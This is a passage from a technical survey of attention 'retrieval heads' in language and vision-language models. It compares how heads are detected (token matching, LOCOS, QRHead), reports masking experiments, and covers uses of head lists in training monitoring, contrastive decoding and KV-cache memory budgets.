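| Realistic names, varied text | 94 | 76 | 0.37 |
| Codes for names, repeated filler | 74 | 61 | 0.34 |
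| Records only | 100 | 87 | 0.32 |
| Codes for names, varied text | 67 | 58 | 0.29 |

These overlaps are large. Llama has 1,024 heads, so a random set of 112 would share about 14 with the 129. Models generally did better on real questions when their training set brought out more of the real-data heads. The rank correlation was 0.75 for Llama on MuSiQue and 1.00 on SummHay, but only 0.22 on MDQA, and each figure is based on a handful of training sets. Masking the highest-scoring heads also hurt performance on all three tasks more than masking random ones did.

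Zhao and colleagues conclude that the right heads are necessary for good performance but not sufficient. The fifth row is the best evidence that they are not sufficient. Training on records brought out slightly more of the real-data heads than training on the best artificial set did, yet the model scored 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the artificial set.

To find what was missing, they took the outputs of certain heads from the model trained on real data and inserted them into a model trained on artificial data. On MDQA, a Llama model trained on records scored 0.48. Replacing the outputs of 71 heads identified as retrieval heads in both models raised the score to 0.73, compared with 0.50 for random heads. The two models shared many retrieval heads, but the outputs of those heads were more useful in the model trained on real data.

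A list based on token matching can't reveal this difference. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing a failure caused by ignoring heads' outputs. But a head's output depends on both where it attends and what it receives from earlier layers, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the earlier layers. The pattern was also inconsistent. With another artificial version of MDQA, inserting random heads' outputs worked better than inserting those of the shared heads (0.70 against 0.51). When the researchers trained the whole model instead of only its attention heads, the shared heads lost their advantage.

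#### Finding the passage and writing the answer

On SummHay, the list of detected heads depends heavily on what the detector counts as retrieval. The model answers with only a pair of document numbers, so Zhao and colleagues scored heads in two ways. One score measures retrieval of the number, and the other, the insight score, measures retrieval of any part of the passage supporting the statement. The insight score can't require the attended word to match the generated one, because the model writes only numbers.

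The scores were compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when no head has a nonzero score in both.

| Comparison | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MuSiQue and SummHay numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MuSiQue and SummHay passages | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| SummHay numbers and SummHay passages | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The heads found on single-fact questions are largely the same as those found on three-fact questions, at least when both scores count only the final answer. But within SummHay, the heads that find the passage are almost entirely different from those that fetch its number. In Llama, the passage-finding heads are mostly in the middle layers.

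Measuring outputs probably wouldn't have merged the two groups. A head that locates the supporting passage so that a later head can retrieve the number may not push the output toward the answer token, in which case LOCOS would miss it. Summing attention over the passage would detect such a head better.

### Heads that change from word to word

Lin and colleagues argue that the heads doing the retrieving change over the course of an answer, which a fixed list does not allow for. They applied the token-matching rule one token at a time. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier, so the model couldn't have memorised it.

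Even in a task that is pure copying, the active heads change a good deal from one token to the next. On Llama-3.1-8B, 13 heads on average copied at a given step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once during the test. The overlap between the heads active at one token and the next was only 0.28, measured as the number active at both steps divided by the number active at either. In the other four models it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

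#### How much a fixed list leaves out

Lin and colleagues argue that even a longer fixed list wouldn't cover the active heads. They show that the overlap between the active heads and the list shrinks as the list grows. On Llama-3.1-8B, it falls from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100.

Their figures show the opposite. If 13 heads are active and the list has 100, the overlap can be at most 13 divided by 100, or 0.13, even when all 13 are on the list. The measured value of 0.124 is close to that maximum, and the overlap shrinks only because the list contains more heads that are idle at that step.

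The same arithmetic gives a minimum for the share of active heads that a fixed list contains:

| Model | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 81% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 75% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 60% | 89% | 99% |

A list of 100 heads chosen by average score includes nearly all the copying heads, though a list of 20 can miss many. The average doesn't show when each head works, so it doesn't show which ones the model needs for the next word.

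Lin and colleagues' masking results suggest that this timing matters. When they masked active heads, several previously idle heads from the top 20 began to copy, but accuracy still fell. They conclude that no other heads can replace the active ones. The scoring probably exaggerates how badly the model failed, though, because a single wrong character in the identifier counts as a complete failure. If the identifier has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get the whole identifier right only 12% of the time.

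#### The same question without token matching

They repeated the analysis on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, with a score that doesn't require a match:

score(h) = (attention to the supporting facts) / (attention to everything except the first tokens and the most recent ones)

Masking the heads with the highest scores at each step again did far more damage than masking a fixed list. This comparison is fairer than the one on the needle test because choosing the heads didn't require knowing the next token. The result suggests that averaging loses information even without the token match.

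The score can be high even for a head that barely attends to the supporting facts, because it excludes attention to the first and most recent tokens. A head with 0.96 of its attention on those tokens, 0.03 on the facts and 0.01 elsewhere scores 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. Measuring outputs could help here, since such a head may add very little from the facts to the residual stream, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

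One experiment tested whether choosing new heads at each retrieval is useful in practice. The model had access only to the parts of the text that five heads attended to most. These heads were either fixed or chosen each time by a small network that predicted which heads were active.

On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.559 with changing heads and 0.510 with fixed ones. Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads, at 0.539 against 0.499, and on the other three models the difference was less than 0.02. With ten heads instead of five, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.388 with changing heads and 0.377 with fixed ones, and random heads did about as well. So a fixed list works nearly as well for finding the right part of a text, and the main evidence for changing heads comes from the masking experiments.

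### Images have no token to match

A vision-language model cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and turns them into vectors that join the text tokens in the input. Attention heads can read from these positions like any others. But an image patch isn't a token in the vocabulary, so it can never match the token the model generates, and every head scores zero on images under the token-matching rule.

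#### Reading text in pictures

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, changed the rule as little as they could to apply it to images. They turned needle tests into pictures of text and recorded which patches contained the answer. A head gets credit when the model generates a token of the answer and the head's most-attended position is one of those patches. They call the heads that pass a threshold optical character recognition (OCR) heads.

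The new rule for images is looser than the old rule for text. If the picture shows the passkey 1234, a head that attends to the "1" while the model writes "4" gets credit, but it would get none under the text rule.

A looser rule would find more heads, and partly different ones, even if the model handled text and images in exactly the same way. This matters for two of their conclusions. They found 91.3% more OCR heads than text retrieval heads on average, and inferred that reading images involves more heads. They also inferred that the two groups are clearly distinct because the overlap between them was low, at 0.35 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.13 in InternVL2-8B by Lin and colleagues' measure. Applying the new rule to ordinary text would have shown how much of these differences came from the rule.

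Another of their results suggests that the groups aren't so separate. When Qwen2-VL-7B reasoned step by step about text in images, the ten best text retrieval heads had an average OCR score of 0.29, not far below the 0.40 of the ten best OCR heads. But the OCR heads scored only 0.01 on copying from text. Some text retrieval heads evidently also retrieve text from images, while the top OCR heads seem to specialize in it.

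#### One rule for text and images

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces token matching with the QRHead score, which measures attention from the question to the evidence. The score includes the "N/A" correction that Zhang and colleagues used for ranking passages. This method works the same way whether the evidence is text or an image.

They ranked the heads of six models on needle tests and compared the top 5% from each kind of test. The lists for text and ordinary images shared 51% of their heads on average, ranging from 18% to 64%. The lists for text and pictures of text shared 79%. Two random lists of this size would share about 5%. Which heads rank highest seems to depend more on what the model has to retrieve than on whether it arrives as words or pixels.

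Li and colleagues' 79% is about 0.65 on Baek and colleagues' measure, far above the 0.13 to 0.35 that Baek and colleagues found on nearly the same question. The two studies used different models and measured attention at different moments, so we can't be sure why they disagree. But Li and colleagues used one rule for both kinds of input, whereas Baek and colleagues changed the rule along with the input. OCR heads probably seem distinct at least partly because Baek and colleagues required a token match for only one kind of input.

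#### What masking did

Masking gives better evidence for a real difference. Baek and colleagues masked 20 heads of each kind and measured F1 on two tasks about pictures of documents and two about text, with these results:

| Model and task | Random heads masked | OCR heads masked | Text retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, single-page documents | 75.1 | 59.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, multi-page documents | 67.7 | 47.7 | 62.4 |
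| Qwen2-VL, Natural Questions (text) | 57.3 | 56.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, HotpotQA (text) | 48.9 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| InternVL2, single-page documents | 38.3 | 24.2 | 38.2 |
| InternVL2, multi-page documents | 34.6 | 20.7 | 36.1 |
| InternVL2, Natural Questions (text) | 57.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| InternVL2, HotpotQA (text) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 25.7 |

OCR heads mattered most for pictures and hardly at all for text, while text retrieval heads mattered most for text. Gema and colleagues didn't make this crossed comparison for literal and non-literal questions. Disabling each set of heads did more damage on its own kind of task, so a difference in task difficulty or in the heads' overall importance can't explain the pattern.

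Natural Questions on InternVL2 is an exception, since masking the text retrieval heads did not hurt performance there. On images, masking these heads hurt performance in Qwen2-VL but made no difference in InternVL2. This fits the overlap figures, which show that the lists overlap more in Qwen2-VL.

Li and colleagues masked the heads they had identified in Qwen3-VL-8B and tested the model on questions about long documents and slide decks. Its score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on the documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on the slides. However, the masked heads came from the combined lists of four kinds of needle test, and masking random heads also lowered the scores considerably, to 32.2% and 52.6%. About 27 points of the first drop and 44 of the second are therefore specific to the chosen heads.

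A more precise test on the needle tasks blocked only the attention from the question and the answer to the evidence, leaving the rest of each head's work unchanged. Retrieval still got much worse, so the heads matter at least partly because they read the evidence, and not just because they are useful in general.

They also found that masking heads only while the model answered did much less damage than masking them while it read the prompt as well. Token matching, OCR scoring and LOCOS score heads only during the answer, so they can all miss important heads, even if they measure the heads' outputs.

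#### Short and long contexts

The top heads also changed with the length of the input. Only 60% of the top image heads at 8,000 tokens were still among the top heads at 128,000, compared with 71% for text. Filling the haystack with more images also changed the top heads, again with more change among image heads than text heads.

Despite these changes, a list of heads made in one setting can still be useful in another. When Li and colleagues masked the heads found at 8,000 tokens, accuracy on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more fell to 0% for images and 9.1% for text. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens reduced accuracy on short inputs to 0% for both. The heads that stayed on the list may have been the essential ones, or losing any large part of the group may be enough to break retrieval.

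#### Whether outputs would help with images

In principle, LOCOS could score heads on images with the same formula, because an image patch has a value vector, as a word does. Gema and colleagues tested Gemma-3 only on text, although it can process images.

LOCOS would probably work best on pictures of text, where a head can read a name from a patch and write it. In Li and colleagues' image test, the model has to find a small picture inside a larger one and choose the matching picture from several options. A head that finds the small picture need not push the output toward the right option's label, which depends on a later comparison. LOCOS could therefore give that head a score near zero, while a sum of attention over the picture would detect the head.

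## Findings and tools that rest on attention-based head lists

By late 2026, researchers were using lists of retrieval heads to follow a model's training, compare architectures, reduce invented answers and save memory. Most of these lists come from attention alone. A tool can work well with an incomplete list, because it only has to improve the result. But a claim about how many retrieval heads a model has, or when they form, needs a list with few omissions.

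### Tracking heads during training

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model through 200 billion tokens of extra training, which extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. At six points they computed every head's token-matching score and applied the usual threshold of 0.1. The number of retrieval heads and their average score rose.

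They recommend the score as an efficient way to monitor training because it works on the raw model, whereas ordinary benchmarks require some fine-tuning first. Their evidence is the score's correlation with the fine-tuned model's results on three long-text benchmarks. They ran the same comparison for the pass-or-fail needle test and for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct needle answer. The table gives the correlations, with the sign reversed for perplexity because lower is better.

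| Measure | RULER | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Average retrieval score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Needle test, pass or fail | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity of the needle answer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Each correlation uses only six points, and any two things that improve during training will correlate. Perplexity did at least as well as the head scores on every benchmark. It also works on the raw model and doesn't need the attention weights, so there seems to be little reason to monitor the heads instead. Counting retrieval heads did no better on average than the needle test, which Liang and colleagues criticise for levelling off too early.

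The head scores have their lowest correlation on LongBio, but this is not good evidence that the detector's token matching misses heads that handle rewording. We would expect missing those heads to lower the correlation, because LongBio includes questions that paraphrase the text or use pronouns. However, perplexity also has its lowest correlation on LongBio, and it doesn't depend on a list of heads.

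Liang and colleagues also conclude that the original training largely determines which heads retrieve, and that later training strengthens them. The top 30 heads at the first two points had 24 in common, and each later pair had 28 or 29. These overlaps are between neighbouring points, so the first and last lists could share as few as 17 heads if every change brought in a new one. The model could already handle 32,000 tokens at the start, so the experiment can't show when the heads first formed.

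### Counting heads to explain why width helps

Designers can divide the same attention parameters among many narrow heads or a few wide ones. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models from scratch to find out which works better, then counted the heads with token-matching scores of at least 0.1. The table shows results for their models with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs, and covers only the layers that can attend to the whole text. The total numbers of heads follow from the percentages the paper reports for the narrowest model.

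| Head width | Total heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changes with head width, but a head of width 512 has four times as many parameters as one of width 128. Tokui and colleagues therefore suggest that models with wide heads retrieve better partly because they use more of their parameters for retrieval.

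This explanation depends on the detector missing similar shares of heads in each model, but it might miss a larger share in the narrow one. If four narrow heads split the work of one wide head, each might attend most to the matching word only occasionally and fall below the threshold. For the narrow model's share to reach 26%, the detector would need to have missed about 18 heads there and none in the wide model. That is more than twice as many as it found, so the difference probably wouldn't disappear, but it could be a good deal smaller.

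The paper's other experiments don't use the attention-based score. In one, long-text training with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen improved the RULER score by 0.0, 4.0 and 7.4 points for head widths of 128, 256 and 512. Unfreezing the matrices added about two points at each width. The benefit of wide heads therefore seems to come largely from how the rest of the network adapts to them.

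They also widened the two sides of a head separately. The model scored 37.8 with wide queries and keys but narrow values, and 31.3 with the reverse, the same as with narrow heads throughout. This suggests that the bottleneck was finding the right position, not carrying information away from it. However, the results varied considerably between runs, and 8 of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tests. Value width might matter more on a benchmark whose answers reword the text.

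If token matching misses heads that retrieve without copying, the conclusions of the two studies would change as follows:

| Conclusion | Uses the score? | Effect of missed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-A13B needs more than 150 billion tokens of extra training | no | none |
| Head scores can monitor training | yes | the score could level off while other kinds of retrieval still improve |
| The original training determines which heads retrieve | yes | true only of copying heads |
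| Wide heads improve retrieval | no | none |
| Models with wide heads devote a larger share of their heads to retrieval | yes | the difference could shrink or grow |
| Width helps even when the attention matrices are frozen | no | none |

Tokui and colleagues also found that most retrieval heads existed before the long-text training stage. On average, 4 of 7 did at width 128, 8 of 8.3 at width 256 and 5 of 6.3 at width 512. The finding agrees with Liang and colleagues' result, but both groups used token matching, so their agreement isn't evidence about heads that the score can't detect.

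### Contrasting a model with a damaged copy

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, use token matching to reduce invented answers. All three authors of the LOCOS paper worked on this earlier method. It runs the model alongside a copy with its highest-scoring heads masked and favours words that the intact model finds likelier than the damaged one does:

new score = (1 + α) · log p_intact − α · log p_masked

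The weight α is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the correction is stronger when that prediction is more uncertain. Suppose the intact model gives the right name a probability of 0.4 and a wrong name 0.5, while the masked copy gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With α = 1, the right name scores 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and the wrong one 0.5²/0.6 = 0.42, so the right name now ranks first.

If masking makes no difference to a prediction, the two terms combine to give log p_intact, so the prediction stays the same. A list that misses the heads for non-literal retrieval would therefore neither help nor hurt much on non-literal questions.

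On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy from 60.6% to 66.1% on NQ-Swap, where the document gives a different answer from the one the model may remember, and from 69.8% to 74.5% on MuSiQue with documents and chain of thought. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.4% on a test of following detailed instructions, and recall of facts without a document barely changed.

Gema, Jin and colleagues also masked random heads and report that the comparison supports choosing retrieval heads. A simpler method, which contrasts the model's outputs with and without the document, reached 74.2% on NQ-Swap but did slightly worse on MuSiQue, at 73.0%. Masking more heads tended to improve summaries but lower accuracy on NQ-Swap, perhaps because the additional heads had less to do with retrieval.

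#### Training on the contrast

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki use the same contrast between an intact model and a copy with masked heads to train a model. Both versions answer the same requests, and further training teaches the model to prefer the intact version's answers. Ma and Okazaki masked 40 heads with token-matching scores above 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 79 heads above 0.05 in Qwen3-8B. The requests averaged 64 tokens, but the training improved results on texts of 128,000 tokens.

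They also trained models on answers from copies with other heads masked, to test whether the choice of heads mattered. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, at an input length of 128,000 tokens.

| Heads masked in the copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no extra training) | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
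| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

On Llama, masking only non-retrieval heads produced about a third of the gain. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the retrieval heads. This was clearest in ranking passages by relevance, where masking retrieval heads raised the score from 13.7 to 18.2 and masking either set of random heads lowered it to about 11.

On Qwen3-8B, training with random heads did slightly better than training with retrieval heads at this length. At the four shorter lengths, random heads lowered the score and retrieval heads raised it a little.

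Ma and Okazaki attribute the smaller gain on Qwen3 to the spread of its retrieval scores. If many heads can retrieve, the unmasked ones compensate, and the damaged copy's answers aren't bad enough to teach the model much. An incomplete list of heads would have the same effect. This is a real possibility, because disabling the token-matching heads did little damage to Qwen3-8B in the NoLiMa experiment. Running the same training with heads from another detector would help decide between the two explanations. Ma and Okazaki list their reliance on a copying test as a limitation.

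The training targeted the masked heads, and in Llama it raised their retrieval scores by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The masked heads came to copy more often, but the score doesn't measure whether other forms of retrieval improved too.

### Using attention to point at the right passage

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 QRHeads, which Zhang and colleagues select by their attention from the question to the relevant document. Before generating each token, the method averages these heads' attention to each token in the text, with some weight on earlier steps. It then selects the tokens that account for at least 95% of the total, up to 8,192 tokens, and increases the attention that every head in the model gives them.

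The method adds log β to the selected tokens' attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies their weights by β relative to those of the other tokens. If β is 2 and the method selects one token with a weight of 0.05, that token's new weight is 0.10/1.05, or about 0.095.

With texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of multi-step questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on a test of checking claims against whole books. Ye and colleagues also tried 16 random heads, and a version that selected the tokens once instead of at every step:

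| Task for Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | Random heads | Selected once | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Following a path through a graph, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 63 | 64 | 66 |

Using random heads produced nearly half the gain on LongBench v2, so part of the benefit there comes from sharpening attention in general. It produced almost none of the gain on the graph task, where the model has to find a new connection at each step.

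The graph task also shows that locating information is different from using it. As the list of connections grew, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, but the share of attention they gave it had dropped sharply. The 16 heads only have to locate the right text, as in Zhang and colleagues' search engine, so the method's success isn't evidence that attention can identify the heads that produce an answer.

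#### HeadMem

*HeadMem* reads a document before any questions arrive and keeps only an index of compressed keys for its 16 chosen heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the index takes up 448 bytes per token, compared with 131,072 for the full KV cache. When a question arrives, the heads' attention selects 2,048 tokens for the model to reread. The index stores no values, so it contains nothing that these heads would write.

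On RULER-style tasks with 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 72.1 with this index and 69.4 with the full cache. BM25, the word-matching search method, scored 66.0. The choice of heads mattered, because combining the attention of all the heads gave a much worse index than BM25.

*HeadMem* also masks the chosen heads while the model processes the full text, to test whether the model itself depends on them. The table gives scores on the same kind of tasks with 32,000 tokens. The random heads come from the same layers as the chosen ones, and their scores are medians over 10 to 23 sets.

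| Model and number of heads masked | No masking | Random heads | Chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 82.5 | 79.3 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | 82.5 | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 44.1 |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than others in the same layers. But Llama kept about two thirds of its score without the 16 heads that work so well as an index, so other heads must also retrieve. Masking 64 heads nearly eliminated retrieval, although masking random heads from the same layers caused a drop almost half as large.

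*HeadMem* calls the chosen heads "token-matching heads". These heads find words from the question in the text, and in Llama, many of them then attend to whatever follows the match, as induction heads do. This matching differs from that in Wu et al.'s score, which compares the attended word with the word the model generates.

This description doesn't fully explain the results on NoLiMa, where the question and the needle share almost no words. At 32,000 tokens, the score was 17.9 with the index, 0.3 with BM25 and 15.5 with the full text. The 2,048 selected tokens are about 6% of the text, so chance can't account for the result. The heads must also respond to related meanings to some extent.

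The index does badly when finding one fact depends on finding another. In one task, the text assigns a value to a variable, assigns that variable to a second one, and so on through five statements. The question mentions only the value, so its words help find the first statement but not the rest. The index never selected all five. Forcing all five into the selection raised Llama's score from 35.8 to 98.8. A different detector wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the index consults its heads only once, before the model has identified what to look for next.

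### Would attention-based memory budgets starve the wrong heads?

HeadKV and similar methods give more KV cache memory to heads with high retrieval scores. In the LOCOS paper, Gema and colleagues predict that attention-based budgets will give too little memory to heads that write the answer without attending very strongly to its source.

In most current models, several heads share each set of keys and values, so engineers can't save memory one head at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads but only 256 sets, so deleting a word from one set removes it for four heads. A method therefore has to combine the heads' scores, and *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) averages their attention. Averaging can hide a single important head. If one head in a group scores 0.8 and the other three score 0, the group averages 0.2, which is less than a group whose four heads each score 0.25.

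*SGD-KV* gives a typical formula for turning scores into memory:

budget = (S · L · H · R) · M + fixed part

S is the group's share of the total score, L · H is the number of groups, R is the fraction of memory to keep, and M is the length of the text's middle section. The fixed part covers the first and most recent tokens, which every group keeps. If M is 100,000 and R is 5%, a group with an average score can keep 5,000 tokens from the middle, and a group with a tenth of that score can keep 500. A group with a score of zero can keep none, so it loses the needle if the needle is in the middle.

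A small budget can still keep the needle. *SGD-KV* fills each group's budget with the tokens that have received the most attention. In the LOCOS paper's illustrative example, the head gives "Kiasma" 0.08 of its attention in a text of 3,000 tokens, which would probably rank the word high enough to fit easily within even a 500-token budget. The needle is more likely to be lost when the system has to compress the text before receiving the question, because nothing yet marks the needle as important. In *HeadMem*'s tests with 128,000 tokens, four methods that compressed the text in advance scored between 6.9 and 10.3.

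Gema and colleagues propose using LOCOS scores instead of attention scores to set these budgets and to choose which heads to mask in methods such as DeCoRe. They leave testing both uses to future work, and apparently nobody had published either test by early December 2026.

The choice of which heads get more memory matters. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* reports a score of 67.60 when memory budgets followed each head's attention to the current text, 58.86 when budgets were equal, and 57.14 when the same unequal budgets went to the wrong heads. In *ARC-KV* (2026), replacing a fixed set of unequal budgets with equal ones lowered accuracy on questions about long passages by 1.7 to 16.2 points.

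Some new methods still use the original detector. *RoCoKV* (November 2026) computes retrieval scores on the needle test once per model and reuses them for every dataset. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also sets budgets once per model, but from the attention that heads receive on ordinary documents. Others, such as *ChampionKV* (2026), adjust the budgets to each input and don't need a list of heads. A fixed list from LOCOS would have to compete with these methods too.

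LOCOS budgets could also give some useful heads too little memory. LOCOS favours heads that contribute directly to the answer, so a head that finds the passage for later heads to use might get a low score. Many heads have negative LOCOS scores, which the budget formula can't use without some adjustment. A fair test would compare LOCOS budgets with budgets from the attention-only control on both NoLiMa and ordinary needle tests, using the same total memory and the same rule for choosing tokens. If the prediction is right, LOCOS should have its largest advantage on NoLiMa when memory is very tight.
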